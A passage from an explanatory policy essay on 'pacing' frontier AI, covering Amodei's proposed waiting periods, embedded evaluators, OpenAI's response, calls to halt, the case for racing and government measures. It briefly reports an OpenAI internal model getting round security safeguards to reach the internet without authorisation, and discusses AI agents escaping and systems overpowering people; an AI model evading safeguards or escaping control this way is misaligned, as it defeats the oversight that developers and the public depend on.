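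This is a good argument about research, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, and neither task requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei himself says that society needs time to deliberate about AI.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
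- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to embedded evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops and are allowed to publish their findings. Agreements between companies are legally harder, because competition law can treat talks between rivals as collusion. Amodei therefore wants the American government to grant a narrow waiver for talks about safety. Companies could not get an equivalent waiver from the European Commission, which stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

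ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that Amodei's proposals for agreements with rival states start with what seems most feasible. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

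Nuclear arms control is a better model for the aim of limiting AI than for the means of verifying those limits. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Inspectors would need access to the building, or to records of how the chips were used.

### Five principles for a law

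On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table is based on the summary in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
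| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could forbid a release or an internal training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff inside each company who can see what its employees see |
| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Thresholds that block more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match |

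The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Companies have used AI for years in routine tasks such as filtering data, so the law needs some way to draw a line, and he thinks a waiting period is a promising way to do it.

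Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Complying with the new rules would not protect a company from being sued for harm it had caused carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but criticizes much else in Amodei's essay.

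Anthropic has started on some of this without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

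Anthropic is moving over 100 staff to safety work and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* quotes him as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial" (Constantin, 2026). The delay is substantial commercially, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but small compared with the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. At 14 days per model, Anthropic would have to train 26 frontier models to add one year.

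Competition between companies probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival never waits. A 90-day wait for each model would use up that lead after one model, and a 14-day wait would use it up after about six. If every company had to wait equally long, none would lose its place, which is the main reason to put the wait into law.

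### OpenAI's agreement and its own limits

Altman replied to the September essay within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would match the commitment on embedded evaluators and that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman accepted that the shift to safety would have downsides, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust waiver before acting.

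Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI also said that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while this safety work continued.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out their position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They regard human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

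Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh for the thresholds, which could stop a company that failed to demonstrate its safeguards. It seems fair for the evolving limits, which don't rule anything out yet because they can move and nobody has given them a value.

OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be ten, and a better model's would be lower. Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks, which stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. But training by trial and error can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the gains that matter most for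 AI research.

### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

If each generation of AI takes G days to build the next, and the law adds a wait of w days, the loop runs at this fraction of its former pace:

G / (G + w)

The table counts a month as 30 days and assumes that work on the next model stops completely during the wait.

| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
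|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 93% of the old pace | 75% | 67% |
| Three months | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| One month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The upper rows are more realistic now because a large training run alone can take three months or more, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow the loop by roughly a tenth. If each generation took only a month, the same wait would cut the number of generations per year from twelve to about eight, and a 90-day wait would cut it to three.

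A fixed wait thus has more effect as the loop speeds up, and nobody has to decide whether a take-off has begun. It also sets a minimum length for each generation, so by Ord's reasoning even a 14-day wait would rule out a literal singularity. If the first generation lasts three months and each later one half as long as the one before, ten generations take about 180 days without a wait. They would take about 320 days with a 14-day wait after each generation, a little over two years with a 60-day wait and about three years with a 90-day wait.

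These figures are upper limits on the delay, because a company's staff could keep working during the wait, with the previous model to help them. If the previous model did research half as fast as the new one, a 90-day wait would lengthen a three-month generation to four and a half months instead of six. The company could also use the wait for a training run based on methods it had already developed.

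Companies could also get round the rule. Someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could make many small improvements to one model without any of them counting as significant. Safety research and capability research overlap too. A better way to find a model's mistakes, for instance, can help make it both safer and more capable. A law would probably need the embedded evaluators as well, since hardly anyone else could see what a company was using its newest model for.

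### The case for stopping

Häggström objects to pacing because he thinks AI development needs to stop. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. When Amodei first proposed pacing, Häggström took it as an offer to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). That fits the calculation above well if generations take six months. With one-month generations, the 14-day wait would slow the car to about 61.

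Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would reach the point where the company could no longer stop them. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay a catastrophe he considers likely by 84 days, less than three months. He thinks six generations may well be too many, which would make the delay even shorter. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Häggström's calculation is therefore a much stronger objection to Anthropic's voluntary wait than to the proposed law, which comes close to the extra year or two Amodei seeks. But even the longer waits don't answer Häggström's basic complaint, because extra time helps only if people use it to find a safe way to proceed.

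The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, had already called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio both signed it.

The statement would still allow AI short of superintelligence, so many of the benefits could continue. But if Irving is right that the fundamental debates will stay open until it is too late, scientists may never reach the consensus required to lift the prohibition, which would then become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

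Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so training gives a system aims that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such aims would have little use for people and could easily overpower them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. They conclude that every country has to stop, because a single project anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. They would ban anyone from owning more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they accept that states might have to use force against a data centre operating in breach of the rules.

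If its premises are true, the argument rules out pacing. The premise that training cannot reliably give a system the aims its developers want has some support, since Pachocki concedes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how these systems behave in new situations. The conclusion that extinction is nearly certain is much less secure, because it also requires that the system's aims conflict badly with human survival, that earlier and weaker systems don't show the problem clearly enough for people to fix it, and that no safeguard holds.

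Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification, because the parties would not trust one another.

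The restriction on research is the most intrusive part, but a limit on computing would not stay effective without it. If training efficiency tripled every year, a training run at a fixed limit would, after two years, match one that used nine times as much computing today. Inspectors can find large clusters of chips, which need buildings and electricity, much more easily than a few researchers with a new algorithm.

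Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states would build AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that careful developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He also rejects comparing AI development to a throw of the dice, because developers can change the odds by choosing better safeguards.

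Mowshowitz accepts that developers' choices matter, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risk very small. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and that its best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up. He also concedes that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without leading, though less strongly, which weakens his case for staying in the lead.

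The proposal known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", calls on companies to stop even if their rivals carry on. Häggström supports it, as do Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Häggström argues on moral grounds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued against the proposal.

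A company that stopped alone would not directly slow AI development much, because other companies would probably catch up within months. Most of the benefit would have to come from shocking governments into action, since giving up hundreds of billions of dollars would be a far more convincing warning than another essay. But governments might ignore the warning, and the company would then have lost its influence over how anyone builds the technology.

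### The case for pressing ahead

In 2025 David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as an AI adviser after the 2024 election, made much of the case for pressing ahead. In a post that August he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were close together and kept overtaking one another, contrary to the prediction that one would improve itself and leave the others behind. In October he accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors.

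Sacks was right that the leading models were close in capability, and they still are. That is good evidence against a single company pulling far ahead, but it does little to rule out a general acceleration in which several companies speed up together. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest this kind of acceleration. On regulatory capture, Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which makes them an odd way to hold back small firms, though they could still make it harder for a new company to join the leaders.

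Over the autumn, President Trump came to accept that AI has dangers, but he continued to oppose strong rules. In early November, after the "hoax" remark, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

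Competition with China is the most serious argument for this position. Advanced AI could bring large military and economic advantages, Chinese companies will keep developing it, and American rules would slow only American companies. Amodei estimates the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies had to wait 60 days per generation while Chinese companies kept their pace, a lead of that size would last three to six generations, or two to four with a 90-day wait.

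How much this matters depends on the speed of the take-off. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a country gains more from using AI well than from having the best model a few months early, so a short delay would do little strategic harm. In a fast take-off, the leader's systems would improve so much in a few months that the lead could be decisive. But the leader would also be most likely to lose control of its systems in a fast take-off, and that would endanger China as much as the United States. The argument for racing is strongest if take-off is fast and AI is easy to control, but there is little evidence that controlling it is easy.

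If no model is about to improve itself rapidly, it is harder to justify Sacks's position that a delay of two or three months would lose the race.

Amodei accepts that the lead matters and wants to protect it with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He thinks slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up little advantage and could make AI much safer. This seems reasonable for a 14-day wait, but less so for a longer one that China did not match. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was the main dissenter among the technology executives who responded to the September essay, according to Parekh. His dissent is not very informative, because slower frontier development would require fewer of the chips Nvidia sells.

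### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace. The objection applies whether that pace is too fast or too slow. Anthropic decided how long to wait, which models the wait covers and when its experiment ends. People outside the company bear much of the risk but had no say in these decisions.

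Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and doesn't crash. Airlines became so safe partly because a regulator can ground a type of aircraft that has a dangerous fault, and the airlines cannot decide for themselves when it flies again.

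Karpf's objection is compatible with pacing, and Amodei would accept much of it, since he asks for a law and for an agency that could lengthen the wait. The objection counts more heavily against relying on voluntary steps instead of a law, because companies have strong reasons to abandon such steps when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic also has new shareholders, and in the week before Amodei's second essay its shares had fallen below the price they paid.

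Yet governments have been slow to act, and a company that voluntarily adopts a 14-day waiting period does more than one that holds off until there is a law. Legislators can also learn from its experiment whether a waiting period is workable and what its drawbacks are.

### What governments have done

The main American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed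 The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The White House has since set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines are short for a government, but Anthropic could begin training its next model in January, before the standards exist.

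An auditor can check only whether a company meets the standards, so the content of the January document matters more than its date. Standards that cover how a company uses its newest models in its own research would fill a gap in existing reporting laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But a company can comply without revealing what share of its research AI does, or how quickly that share is growing.

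The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this (Voice of America, November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

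None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If a company's AI agents in one country escaped and attacked computers in the other, the victims could easily mistake it for a government attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing now for an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than governments normally make policy. They call for ways to see what AI companies are doing, to steer and constrain the process, and to adapt to its effects.

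For **visibility**, Chan and colleagues would have companies report how they decide to use a model more widely in their own research, how they oversee it, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also pay for independent measurement, require outsiders to evaluate a model before a company uses it internally, or place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does at power plants.

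**Steering** includes limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, which would pace development more directly than a wait. Governments could also require companies to run risky tests on networks with no outside connection, and prepare ways to pause particular research in a data centre without shutting down the rest of it. Prizes, tax incentives and guaranteed purchases could direct AI towards safety research or neglected diseases.

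Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such powers could do harm, for example if a government slowed every company except one it favoured. This risk is a good reason to let courts or a legislature review each use of the powers, but a weaker reason not to prepare them, since a government without well-designed powers may improvise worse ones in an emergency.

**Adaptation** matters most where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both use faster AI. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Governments would have to build the factories and stockpiles in advance. Chan and colleagues also want emergency plans for mass unemployment and loss of control. To preserve checks on power, they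 suggest designing government AI systems to obey the law and giving citizens AI tools that help them contest unlawful decisions.

Many of these measures would be worth having however fast change comes. The table compares how they and the more restrictive proposals would turn out in the two extreme cases.

| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If take-off is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on AI's share of AI research | Costs little, and the figures support the slow view | May be the only early warning outside the companies |
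| Isolated networks for risky tests | Prevents incidents like those of 2026 | Makes it harder for stronger systems to escape |
| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | Protects them from attackers who already use AI | Governments will have no time to build them later |
| An incident channel with China | Prevents misunderstandings | Could prevent a war |
| A 14-day wait | Barely noticeable | Rules out very short generations, but buys only months |
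| An international halt | Gives up decades of benefits to prevent a remote danger | May be the only safe choice if control is impossible |

The case for the first four measures is at least as strong if the transition is rapid but continuous, because people can learn from small failures only if companies report them.

Even Narayanan, who opposes most limits on who may build powerful AI, sees a closed loop of self-improvement as a suitable target for regulation. He might therefore object less to a waiting period than to a licence for every new model, though he has not endorsed a waiting period.

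The longer waits are harder to judge. If each generation took a year, a 14-day wait would reduce the pace by about 4%, but a 90-day wait would reduce it by a fifth and delay new medicines that depended on better models. A legislature could begin with a short wait and let the agency lengthen it when companies reported that generations were getting shorter. The agency could respond within weeks only if companies reported often and somebody outside the companies had checked the reports.
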